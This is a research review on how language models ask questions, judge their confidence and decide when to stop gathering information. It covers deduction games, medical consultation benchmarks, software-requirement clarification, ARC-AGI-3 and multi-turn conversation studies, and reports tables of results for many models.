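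This overconfidence may not be specific to hidden information. Joshi notes that a separate benchmark of general confidence ranked Flash-Lite the worst calibrated of 15 models. He argues that general overconfidence would not explain why nearly all of the model's excess error at captures came from the few high-confidence captures. But the error measure squares the gap between the stated probability and the truth, so a few very confident mistakes would dominate the error of any overconfident model.

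Flash-Lite did not always lose when its beliefs were wrong. In one game, it gave one square a 70% chance of holding the royal piece, another 20%, and a third no chance. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won, because that piece was the royal one.

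## Do models check enough before they answer, and stop in time?

Many models answer while several possibilities are still open, and others keep asking questions after they have enough information to answer. The same model can stop too early on one task and too late on another, so it is hard to call any model hasty or cautious in general. Models also tend to be much too sure of their early ideas, which makes it harder for them to tell when to stop. Most of these findings come from models released between 2024 and early 2026.

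### When another question is worth a turn

A sensible stopping rule is to keep asking as long as the expected improvement in the answer outweighs the downside of using another turn. To apply it, the player needs to know how large that downside is and to estimate the chance of being right, both now and after another reply.

Suppose the codebreaker in the two-position Mastermind game has four codes left, 23, 24, 31 and 41, and may announce only one code, for a prize. Announcing a code now gives a 1/4 chance of winning. Guessing 31 first would identify the code, as shown earlier, and raise that chance to 1, so the guess is worth making if it costs less than three-quarters of the prize.

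The guess is worth less if the four codes are 33, 34, 43 and 44, because no single guess can tell all four apart. The best guess leaves two codes indistinguishable, so it raises the chance of winning only from 1/4 to 3/4 and is worth half the prize. If the codebreaker is left with that pair, another guess raises the chance from 1/2 to 1 and is also worth half the prize.

Looking only one check ahead can make a player answer too early. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and the player has to say whether it is on. A guess is right half the time, whether the player has checked one switch or neither. A player who considers only the next check would therefore answer immediately. But checking both switches makes the answer certain, so it is worth doing if the total penalty for the two checks is less than half the prize.

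The rule also depends on the player's beliefs, so an overconfident player can follow it perfectly and still answer too early. A codebreaker might think that 31 has a 90% chance of being the code when the chance is really 75%. They then expect to gain at most 10% of the prize by asking again, and will stop if a turn costs more than that.

### Answers given too early

Many models answered too early in the logic and gene problems by Huang and colleagues. Questions carried no penalty, so a model should normally have kept asking until it had enough information. The instructions for both tasks warned that the starting facts were insufficient and encouraged the models to ask before answering, although those for the logic problems also said to use few questions.

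The table shows results for gene problems with three facts missing. In each, the model knows the rules by which genes switch one another on and off, and must work out whether a particular gene ends up on. "Asked too many" is the share of all problems in which the model kept asking after it had enough information.

| Model | Logic: questions | Logic: had enough | Logic: asked too many | Genes: questions | Genes: had enough | Genes: asked too many |
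| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 4.7 | 95.5% | 81.5% | 2.3 | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5 | 85.8% | 79.0% | 1.9 | 37.5% | 6.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B, high effort | 6.5 | 81.8% | 73.3% | 1.0 | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 | 38.0% | 29.0% | 3.1 | 95.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 3.7 | 27.5% | 23.3% | 0.7 | 5.5% | 2.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro asks roughly three questions in both tasks. This is nearly always enough in the gene problems, where the model stops at exactly the right moment 77.5% of the time, but it is usually too few in the logic problems. GPT-5 asks more questions than it needs in the logic problems and often too few in the gene problems. The difference between tasks is largest for gpt-oss-20B, which asks 6.5 questions in one and one in the other. It answers 52.5% of the gene problems correctly, about the rate expected from a coin toss.

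The gene problems are better evidence than the logic problems that models stop asking too early. In the logic problems, a model may lack information because it asked about the wrong things. But 84% of the gene problems have at most ten genes to ask about, and the models had ten turns, so a model could have solved nearly all of those by asking about every gene. GPT-5 collected enough information in only 60% of the problems, so it must have stopped too early in many of the others.

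The ten-turn limit was not the problem in the logic task either, since raising it to 20 made no significant difference for the models tested.

The weaker models may do even worse in ordinary use than these results suggest, because people who ask a model for help rarely warn it that information is missing. When Huang and colleagues removed that warning, the share of logic problems in which Qwen3-4B-Thinking collected enough information fell by 14 percentage points. In the gene problems, the share fell by 14 points for Qwen3-30B-Thinking and by 5 for gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5-mini showed no measurable change in either task.

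### What happens if an early answer is refused

Huang and colleagues also tried refusing early answers. In logic problems with three missing facts, the software rejected any answer the model gave before its third question and told it to ask another. The model still chose its own questions and could stop any time after the third. Requiring models to continue until they had enough information would have guaranteed success, so the result would have been uninformative.

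| Model | Had enough: normal | Had enough: early answers refused | Questions: normal | Questions: early answers refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 27.5% | 53.2% | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 56.0% | 65.7% | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| gpt-oss-20B, high effort | 81.8% | 82.5% | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 88.7% | 5.5 | 5.6 |

Refusing early answers helps the two Qwen models, but the changes for the other two could be due to chance. Qwen3-30B-Thinking still lacked the necessary facts in almost half the problems, even though it now asked nearly five questions on average. It must often have asked about the wrong attributes or stopped too early after the third question.

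The models also asked more questions than the rule required. Huang and colleagues suggest that a refusal signals to the model that its information is insufficient, which makes it more careful afterwards. If so, these models can ask useful further questions when prompted, but don't reliably recognize on their own that they need to. The refusal also reveals something about how many facts are missing, which a real user may not know. Models can also be trained to pause when a premise is missing, which is a different remedy from refusing their answers.

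### Checking a code before submitting it

Verification means testing a suspected answer before committing to it. The Turing Machine games by Zhang and colleagues are useful for studying verification because a player can prove that a code is right. Only one code satisfies every active rule, so a code that passes all four to six verifiers must be the answer. A player can check up to three verifiers per round, so a full test takes two rounds.

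This also works in the harder mode. Even if the game has secretly swapped the verifiers, a code that passes all of them still satisfies every rule, so the player can confirm it without working out the swaps.

The instructions were to submit a code only when it had passed every verifier or the player's reasoning proved it right. A model that submitted a wrong code had therefore either skipped the full test or misread the results.

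The models used fewer checks than people did. In the standard mode, the four strongest models averaged six or seven verifier checks per win, compared with 11 for the average person. In the harder mode, the three reasoning models averaged six to eight, compared with 17 for the average person. DeepSeek R1 used six in both modes, although players have much more to work out in the harder one.

A model that made only six or seven checks in a whole game could seldom explore several codes and still fully test the final one, so it must usually have relied on reasoning to rule out the alternatives. That can work well in the standard mode, where the best human player won every game with an average of only eight checks. In the harder mode, however, the best human used 20.

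These counts cover won games only, so they don't show how many checks a model had made before it submitted a wrong code. In the harder mode, each model's average comes from only three to eight wins, some of which may have been lucky early answers. The win rates are therefore better evidence of poor checking. The models lost most of the harder games, even though a full test would have exposed any wrong code before they submitted it.

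### Finding a rule and deciding to commit

*Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) turns the card game Eleusis into a test for a single model that penalizes both answering too early and answering too late. In Eleusis, which Robert Abbott invented in the 1950s, one player makes up a secret rule about which cards are allowed, and the others try to discover it by playing cards.

The model holds 12 cards and plays one per turn, and the game accepts or rejects each card according to a secret rule. The rule may be simple, such as "only red cards", or depend on earlier cards, such as "alternate between odd and even ranks". Each turn, the model also writes down its best guess at the rule, rates its confidence from 0 to 10, and decides whether to submit the guess. A guess counts as correct if it would accept and reject the same cards as the secret rule from that point on. Each model played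 78 rounds, with three deals of the cards for each of 26 rules.

A round lasts at most 30 turns, and Louapre scores it as follows:

score = (31 − turns taken) − 2 × wrong guesses

For example, a model that finds the rule on turn 10 after one wrong guess scores 31 − 10 − 2 = 19. Waiting one more turn costs a point and a wrong guess costs two. If p is the chance that the model's rule is right, submitting it now instead of next turn saves one point with probability p and loses two with probability 1 − p. Submitting therefore pays if

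p > 2 × (1 − p)

which means that p must be above 2/3, or about 67%. This is only approximate, because a wrong guess also tells the model that its rule is wrong, which makes guessing slightly more useful than the formula suggests.

To use this threshold, a model has to estimate accurately how likely it is to be right. Louapre tested every rule that a model wrote down with a confidence of 5 or more, even if the model hadn't submitted it. When models reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time. At that accuracy, submitting a rule loses 1.4 points on average.

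The way the test counts turns probably exaggerates this gap. Submitting a correct rule ends the round, so that rule may be counted only once, while a wrong rule can be counted on every turn the model keeps it. This also favours models that hold back a correct rule, because they collect more turns on which they are confident and right. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Louapre found to be the best calibrated, waited the longest. Still, this probably doesn't fully explain a difference as large as 80% versus 20%.

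Most models partly made up for their overconfidence by waiting to submit a rule until their stated confidence reached 80% to 100%. Gemini 3 Flash with low reasoning effort submitted only a third of the time even at 90% confidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 often submitted at 70%, which would be close to ideal for a well-calibrated player but led to many wrong guesses because Haiku was overconfident.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 were the clearest cases of committing too early. The two GPT-5.2 models committed too late, and others lost about as much from wrong guesses as from waiting:

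| Model | Wrong guesses per round | Points lost to wrong guesses | Points lost by waiting with the right rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.13 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | about 1 | about 2 | about 2 |

GPT-5.2 Pro eventually found the rule in 97% of its rounds, more often than any other model, but came only fifth with an average score of about 15. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 17.3, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.0. If GPT-5.2 Pro had submitted its rules as soon as it wrote them down, it could have made two more wrong guesses per round and still gained points.

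Louapre suggests that a good player should lose about equally from wrong guesses and from waiting, but the total loss matters more than the balance, since a player can lose equally from both and still lose a lot. GPT-5.2 loses 4.1 points in total, about the same as Gemini 3 Flash and less than DeepSeek V3.2, although its losses are much less balanced.

Louapre also calculated what each model would have scored if every rule it wrote down had counted as a guess, with no penalty for wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.5 would have gained 3.5 points, and GPT-5.2 Pro more than six. The ranking changed little, so the ability to find the rule accounted for most of the difference between models.

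An example from Claude Haiku 4.5 shows how a model might check its answer better. The secret rule was that ranks come in pairs, such as two sixes and then two nines. Haiku had found this, but added that suits must alternate between spades and diamonds and that each rank could appear only twice. The game had already accepted a third nine, so the last condition was wrong. The suits of the accepted cards did alternate, but only a new card could test whether they had to. The next card had to be another nine, so playing the nine of hearts, if Haiku had it, would have shown whether the suit condition was right.

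Louapre used only one set of instructions and has no human results for comparison, so the scores show how these models differ from one another but not whether people would judge better when to commit.

### Does confidence rise with the evidence?

A model could use its confidence to decide when to stop gathering information if that confidence rose as evidence accumulated. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with four older models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. The models read fixed conversations containing clues about an object or a city. After each clue, they named their best guess, and the researchers measured their confidence in it. The models asked no questions themselves, so the study tested only the confidence signal, not whether models can use it to decide when to stop.

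The researchers measured confidence in several ways. They asked the model for a number from 0 to 100, and they checked how often it gave the same answer across repeated attempts. They also asked it whether the answer was true, and whether the clues were enough to make it the only correct answer. For each of these two questions, they used the probability the model gave to the option meaning "yes".

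The table gives two results for each method in the city game. The first is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, at different stages of the conversation. The second is the percentage of all pairs of turns in a conversation in which confidence rose, minus the percentage in which it fell. It is 100 if confidence always rises and 0 if there is no trend.

| Measure of confidence | Llama 3.1 70B: gap / trend | Qwen2.5 72B: gap / trend |
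| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated number | 65.5 / 17 | 67.0 / 53 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 56.9 / 3 | 68.9 / 13 |
| "Is the answer true?" | 80.0 / 3 | 57.6 / 55 |
| "Are the clues sufficient?" | 5.3 / 82 | 28.3 / 84 |

Llama 3.1 70B was right only 19% of the time on average, yet it was usually very confident, and its stated confidence rose only weakly as it received more clues. Asking it whether the clues were sufficient to answer worked far better. The small gap between this measure and accuracy may partly arise because any measure that stays low will look accurate when most answers are wrong. But that wouldn't explain why the measure rose strongly as clues were added.

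The advantage was less consistent in the game about objects. For Qwen2.5 72B, asking about sufficiency gave a gap of 45.9 and a trend of 67, and the stated number gave almost the same results (47.9 and 68).

Confidence might also rise just because the conversation gets longer. To test this, the researchers replaced the latest clue with an exchange that added no information, such as asking "Is this a valid hint?" and answering "Yes." In the city game, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's confidence that its answer was true from 74% to 85%, while the real clue raised it only to 83%.

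The sufficiency measure distinguished real clues from empty ones better, but still imperfectly. For Llama 3.1 70B in the city game, it rose from 14% to 28% after a real clue and fell to 3% after an empty exchange. An empty exchange shouldn't change the player's belief at all, though Zhang and colleagues treat this fall as a strength. After such a fall, a player that used the measure to decide when to stop might ask unnecessary questions. For Qwen2.5 72B, the measure fell by about the same amount after real clues and empty exchanges.

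These models are too old to show how well current ones judge their own confidence. The Eleusis results come from later models, which were also overconfident, though to very different degrees.

### Judging which evidence is needed

To stop at the right time, a player also has to know which facts the answer depends on. Results from Fan and colleagues' executable games suggest that models often misjudge this. As described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-3.2 did much worse once the researchers removed the replies that the models had called unnecessary. So did the other two models tested. GPT-5.4 called 76% of the replies unnecessary, and its success rate fell from 54.8% to 37.9% without them. Qwen3-max called 62% unnecessary, and its success rate fell from 46.3% to 33.0%.

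Many of the replies were redundant, but the models also discarded some that were needed for the answer. A model that treats necessary replies as redundant might also submit an answer before requesting them. The test measures this only indirectly, because the models had already seen all the evidence and didn't have to decide when to stop.

GPT-5.4 lost about half of the normal games, in which it asked its own questions. If the published error counts cover all 2,370 tasks, it submitted a wrong answer with turns still available in roughly nine out of ten of those losses. GPT-5.4 also failed 45% of the games when it had every reply, so some of these wrong answers must have come from poor reasoning about sufficient information rather than from answering too early.

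### Asking after the answer is settled

Models also often ask needless questions. In logic problems with three facts missing, GPT-5 stopped exactly when it had enough information only 14% of the time. With one fact missing, gpt-oss-20B at high effort asked an average of 4.1 questions. These models may have failed to detect that the facts determined the answer, or they may have asked more questions to check it.

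Such caution can be useful when the penalty for asking a question is small. With three facts missing, GPT-5 asked about 1.6 more questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro and answered 97.3% of the problems correctly, compared with Gemini's 69.8%. By the stopping rule, GPT-5's result is better unless the penalty for each question is more than about 18% of the value of a right answer. Some of GPT-5's advantage probably comes from asking better questions.

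Among the models Huang and colleagues compared, those that asked more questions after they had enough information also tended to get enough information on more problems. The correlation rose from 0.32 with one fact missing to 0.67 with three. This is probably because a model that is slow to stop wastes questions on some problems but finds the missing facts on others. The correlation doesn't show that the extra questions themselves help, because the model asks them when it already has the information it needs for that problem.

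A model may also fail to answer because it hasn't deduced that only one candidate is left. This sometimes happened to o3-mini in the Mastermind games by Golde and colleagues, probably because it misread the scores, which a better stopping rule wouldn't fix. GPT-5.2 Pro's delay in Eleusis is a clearer case of stopping late, because the model wrote down the right rule an average of 4.6 turns before submitting it.

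## Does the same weakness appear outside games?

The same weakness appears in simulated medical consultations and software projects, even with models released in the second half of 2026. The best models have largely overcome it in video games that come without instructions.

Real work is harder to score than Mastermind because nobody can list all the possible answers. A patient could have any of thousands of diseases, and a client could want almost any program. Researchers therefore can't easily calculate how much a question should narrow the possibilities. Instead, they mostly compare how well a model does when it has all the facts with how well it does when it has to ask for them.

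### Asking medical questions in the right order

The medical part of MT-InfoSeek, the test suite by Huang and colleagues, is still fairly close to a closed game. It uses decision trees from clinical guidelines and textbooks, and each finding in a tree determines what to check next. The researchers hide the last few findings on one path, and the model has to ask for them. If a patient has pelvic pain, for example, the model needs to know whether the pain is acute or chronic before it can choose the right examination.

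Models gave the right final answer less often when they asked questions in the wrong order, even if they eventually got every fact they needed. The effect was larger when more facts were missing and the model could also ask about more irrelevant ones. Getting the necessary facts still mattered most, and asking for them in the right order generally came second.

The order of the questions shouldn't matter to a model that uses the replies perfectly, because the same facts lead to the same diagnosis. A model that doesn't know the decision tree may both ask in the wrong order and misinterpret the findings, but this can't fully explain why order matters, because it still mattered when the researchers gave the models the source decision trees word for word. Models may also ask in the wrong order more often on hard cases, which would make order seem more important than it is.

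### Guessing without asking

Medical benchmarks can overstate how well a model asks questions, because the model may be mostly guessing the answers. MediQ, a benchmark from 2024, gives a model some opening information about a patient and a multiple-choice question, then lets it ask for more. When Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-Thinking only the opening information and did not let it ask anything, it still chose the right answer 58% to 69% of the time, depending on the set of questions.

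With the full information, the model scored 86% to 91%, so even perfect questions could add only 22 to 28 percentage points. A model that scores 65% after a long consultation may have obtained almost no useful information from it.

### Written cases and simulated consultations

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,387 cases from medical exams and journals. Each model diagnosed the cases once from a full written record and once by interviewing a simulated patient for up to 20 turns, after seeing only a short note. The paper removed the answer options to make guessing harder, and this change alone lowered scores by 10 to 26 points when models had the full record.

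All 15 models scored lower in the interviews, by 13 to 39 points. GPT-4o fell from 67% to 32%, and Kimi K2.5, the best model in both forms, fell from 72% to 42%. *MTDiag* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which models with nearly perfect scores on written medical questions did much worse when they had to obtain the information in conversation.

Part of the drop may be unavoidable, because an interview may not reveal everything in the written record. But under the same conditions, three resident physicians each diagnosed 27 to 31 of 60 hard cases correctly, while five models each diagnosed 14 to 19. The physicians also needed fewer turns, averaging 7.3 compared with 12.3 for the models. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

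The models' mistakes resemble those in the games. Accuracy levelled off after 6 to 12 turns, although the questions stayed relevant. The researchers examined 943 failed consultations by GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that the reviewers considered decisive. In 40%, it hedged or suggested more tests instead of naming a disease, even when it had enough evidence. The models usually stopped before the turn limit, but the physicians did too, so stopping early is not necessarily a mistake.

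Patients also differ in how clearly they answer, which is not a problem in Mastermind. Mohamed and colleagues kept the medical facts the same and varied how the simulated patient spoke. Accuracy was 7 to 8 points lower with the least educated patients than with the most educated. In one case of heart failure, a patient who talked vaguely about eating too much salt led the model towards stomach problems. When the patient instead mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling, the model asked about breathlessness when lying down and found the right diagnosis.

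Similar trouble appears when real people use the models. Mohamed and colleagues cite a randomised study by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 participants. Language models working alone identified the condition in 94.9% of the medical scenarios, but people using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. The gap may also reflect participants misunderstanding or rejecting what the models told them.

### Newer models as doctors

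*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in November 2026 on 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It then has up to 50 turns, and on each turn it can question a simulated patient or request a test. A program returns the test result from the published case, or replies that the test is unavailable.

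For comparison, the researchers gave each model the patient's full story and all the test results at once. They also used trace transfer, giving every model the records of consultations by GLM-5.3 Flash, which had made the most correct diagnoses. The scores below include partly correct diagnoses, such as those that named the right type of disease but not the exact one.

| Model | Full case supplied | Must ask | Given GLM's consultation |
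| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

Every model scored 25 to 37 points lower when it had to ask for the information. The three weakest models recovered 65% to 71% of that loss when they were given the records of GLM's consultations, so poor questions seem to explain most of it. GPT-6 Luna recovered only about a quarter of its loss this way. But it did at least as well as GLM with the same records, so its questions probably explain why it scored lower than GLM in its own consultations. It used nearly all 50 turns in those consultations, so it did not usually fail by stopping too soon.

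The questions may matter less than the trace transfer suggests, because GLM's records also contained its written interpretations of scans and other images. A model that received these records got some of GLM's reasoning as well as its evidence.

Even with GLM's records, every model scored 10 to 28 points lower than it did with the full case. Failure to ask for information does not explain the whole gap. The full case contains only tests that the original doctors chose to run, and their choice is a clue to the diagnosis. Models may also have seen some of these cases in training and recognise them more easily in full.

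### Clients who leave things out

People who order software rarely state every requirement. Yue and colleagues tested a small version of this problem in March 2026. A model receives a deliberately incomplete description of a web page and tries to reproduce the page. In each of 20 rounds, it writes a full draft and asks one yes-or-no question about how to bring the draft closer to the target page. A second model compares the draft with the target and answers.

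All six models scored slightly higher after 20 rounds than after one. Grok-4.1-fast gained the most, from 53.2 to 57.1 points, while Kimi-k2 hardly improved, from 48.9 to 49.0. GPT-5-mini had the highest final score, at 57.6.

These small gains are weak evidence that the models asked bad questions. Twenty yes-or-no replies provide at most 20 bits of information, which is very little for describing a web page. The models also never received a full description for comparison, so the scores don't show how much worse they did because they had to ask.

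*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) made that comparison with coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs that each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a website for freelancers. The agent starts with some project files and an incomplete request, which might leave out which cancellations qualify for a refund. It can ask a simulated client unlimited questions, but only before it starts programming.

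The table shows how often the finished software passed every test:

| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request and project files only | 6% | 5% |
| The agent may also question the client | 49% | 39% |
| All requirements supplied | 75% | 71% |

Unlike in MediQ, the models could hardly succeed by guessing, so the improvement from 6% to 49% is good evidence that GPT-5.6 Luna asked useful questions. But it still did much worse than when it had all the requirements, even though it could ask unlimited questions and had instructions to clarify the critical details.

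Misunderstood replies probably explain little of the gap. When the client had fully explained a requirement missing from the request, the nine models in the main test later misstated it only 3% to 6% of the time. It is more likely that the models never asked about some requirements.

The strict scoring makes small omissions look worse. Each task has about five requirements, and an agent that misses one fails the whole task. An agent with a 90% chance of meeting each of five requirements, independently of the others, would pass only 59% of the time.

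GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the nine models when they had to ask for the requirements, at 67%. Li and colleagues supplied all the requirements only to the two models in the table, so it isn't clear how many of Astra's 33 failures came from missing information. Some must have come from the programming itself, since even GPT-5.6 Luna failed a quarter of the tasks when it had all the requirements.

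### Games without instructions

The video games in *ARC-AGI-3* test whether a model can discover rules and goals that nobody has told it. Under the scoring rule described earlier, the first level of a five-level game is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15. A model that finishes only the first three levels, as efficiently as people, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions as people on each of those levels, it scores 10%, because the rule squares the ratio of people's actions to the model's. Using fewer actions than people earns a small bonus on a level, but the bonus can't make up for unfinished levels.

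A score of 100% is also more than most people would achieve. Ten people tried each game, and the ARC Prize Foundation could include it if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

In spring 2026, the best models could hardly play the games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games by the two models, which both scored below 1%. The models often noticed what an action did but didn't work out how to use it. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had learned by the sixth step that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture.

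Success could also reinforce a wrong idea. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It kept this belief in the second level, which required pushing objects and matching shapes, and never recovered. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, sometimes including the right one, but kept switching between them. These are mostly failures to draw the right conclusions from what the models had seen, like the persistent errors in the Turing Machine games.

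The software that ran the games made this worse. According to OpenAI, the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves from the record once it grew too long. Fixing both problems produced the threefold improvement mentioned earlier.

Preserved reasoning also made GPT-6 Astra's score depend much less on its reasoning effort setting. Across the six levels ARC Prize tested, the model scored at least 96.7% with preserved reasoning, but as low as 17.5% with only its own notes. In ARC Prize's current results, the best models score close to 100%.

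The visual format may also have held back earlier models. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games as text and tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on them. On the text versions, people no longer had a clear advantage over the model in the number of steps. But these versions could not reproduce the original logic exactly, so they may have been easier in other ways.

These games are still much more limited than a consultation, because their rules are fixed and the player sees the result of every action. Models also don't seem to need a high score on them to ask good medical questions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored below 6% on ARC-AGI-3 in October, yet it made slightly more correct diagnoses than GPT-6 Luna when both had to ask questions.

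### Facts that an agent can look up

Current agents do best when they can find a missing fact themselves, for example by opening a file, searching the web or running a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports leading results in browsing, computer use and software engineering. Tools can also help an agent check its conclusions. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code during the games, it wrote programs to plan its moves and, in one game, to compare its predictions with what it observed.

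An agent can sometimes look things up instead of asking the user. *RealSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents given realistic requests, advises users to state the desired behaviour when they report a bug and the reason when they ask for a new feature. If users leave this out, an agent may be able to infer it from the request and the existing code.

But this works only if the agent can look up the answer. The agents in the Upwork tasks could read the project files in every condition, but most of what the client wanted was not in them. The agents completed only 5% or 6% of the tasks when they didn't ask the client.

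The agent also has to know what to look for. In Ravenda and colleagues' consultations, each test used only one turn, but the models still missed evidence that would have improved their diagnoses. GLM-5.3 Flash requested the most tests and had the highest accuracy. But most models requested slightly more tests in the cases they got wrong than in those they got right, so requesting more tests doesn't by itself improve diagnosis.

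## Why does skill at complete puzzles not carry over?

There are four main explanations, and more than one can be true. Models may have had too little practice with incomplete problems, the conversation itself may confuse them, small errors may add up over many turns, or the tests may be flawed. The best evidence supports one version of the second explanation, that a model's own earlier wrong answers mislead it. The training explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly. Errors add up more slowly than a simple calculation suggests. Flaws in the tests can explain some small gaps but not the largest ones.

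### Training on complete problems

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Qiu, Wu and colleagues argue in *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) that if nearly every training problem contains all the necessary facts, the model learns to answer but not when to withhold an answer. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues likewise describe most training data as plain text or single exchanges in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (2026), although people use the models over many turns. Neither source measures how much of the leading models' training data has this form.

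Qiu and colleagues tested four small models on school mathematics problems with a necessary number removed. If the model replied that it did not have enough information, the software supplied the number. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 1.8% of these problems. The researchers then trained it on an equal mix of complete and incomplete problems, rewarding it for pausing early and for solving the problem afterwards. After this training, it solved 61.6%.

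However, the models had some of the ability before the training. A warning alone that facts might be missing raised the original model's success rate to 21.0%. For the larger Qwen2.5-3B, the warning raised it from 20.6% to 54.9%, and training raised it to 73.5%, so the warning alone produced about two-thirds of the improvement. Untrained models also often wrote something like "we need to know", then made up a value and carried on. Training on complete problems may therefore affect what a model does about a missing fact more than whether it notices one.

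Training improves performance on most tasks, so its benefit here doesn't show that a lack of training caused the weakness. These models also only had to detect that something was missing, while a player in a deduction game has to choose what to ask as well.

The executable games by Fan and colleagues, which require deduction, finding a rule or finding a cause, provide more indirect evidence. The table shows the share of games won, weighted by the number of games of each kind:

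| Model | Deduction | Finding a rule | Finding a cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66% | 50% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 66% | 48% | 33% |
| Qwen3-max | 64% | 42% | 35% |

All four models do best at deduction. Fan and colleagues attribute this to training on mathematics and code, which mostly involve drawing conclusions from stated premises. This result fits the training explanation but doesn't prove it, because the model has to ask questions in all three kinds of game, so the table doesn't compare complete problems with incomplete ones, only different kinds of reasoning.

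Finding a rule or a cause may also just be harder than deduction. By Fan and colleagues' definitions, several rules can fit the examples, and the model has to find the one the designer intended. No people played the games, so we can't tell whether people would find the same kinds of game difficult. When the hidden object is a set, however, three of the four models do better at finding a rule than at deduction (49.6% against 44.6% for GPT-5.4), although only 18 of the games involve deduction about sets.

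Fan and colleagues could check part of this with their existing games by giving the models every reply and comparing the three kinds of game again. If the models still do much worse at finding causes, gathering information explains little of the difference.

Researchers could test the training explanation by training two copies of one model on the same problems for the same length of time. One copy would always receive the complete problem, while the other would have to ask for some of the facts. The researchers would then test both copies on new kinds of puzzle, in complete and interactive forms. If training is the cause, the copies should do about equally well on the complete puzzles, but the one that practised asking should do much better on the interactive ones.

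### Facts that arrive in pieces

A model can do worse in a conversation even when it doesn't need to ask for anything. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split each of 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, mathematics, writing and other tasks into short pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready, then reveals at most one more piece per message. A model that has not yet heard about the melting might answer three hours. When it learns about the melting, it has to replace that answer with the correct one, five hours.

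Across more than 200,000 simulations, 15 models scored 39% lower on average when GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, revealed the instruction over several turns than when they received it all at once. Rewording explains little of this drop, because the models kept 95% of their original score when they received the same pieces as a list in one message. A lack of attempts doesn't explain it either, because the models in conversations could try again after a wrong answer if the user still had facts to reveal.

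Laban and colleagues repeated each conversation ten times. The score in a model's best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles) more than doubled. The models could often still solve the problem, but much less reliably.

A further test on four of the tasks helps to identify the cause. After the user had revealed the facts one by one, a final message repeated them all:

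| How the model received the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As a list in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per message, then all repeated | 66.5% | 76.6% |

In the first and last rows, the model has all the facts in a single message when it gives its final answer. Only the last row has a conversation before that message, and its score is 14 to 18 points lower. The earlier conversation must therefore lower the score even when the model no longer has to piece the facts together. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to guess missing details, propose a full solution too early, and then rely on it even when it is wrong.

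Later work suggests that the model's own messages may also contribute to the failure. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models can do worse at mathematics when their earlier replies stay in the conversation. According to *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), deleting those replies recovers much of the lost performance in some conversations, but on one set of agent tasks it reduced success from near the maximum to zero because the replies contained information the agent needed.

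The problem also affected newer models than those Laban and colleagues tested. In February 2026, Liu, Zhu and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with the facts in a more natural order (*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2026). The average score fell from 91% to 48.5% for GPT-5.2 and from 94.7% to 60.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a reasoning model.

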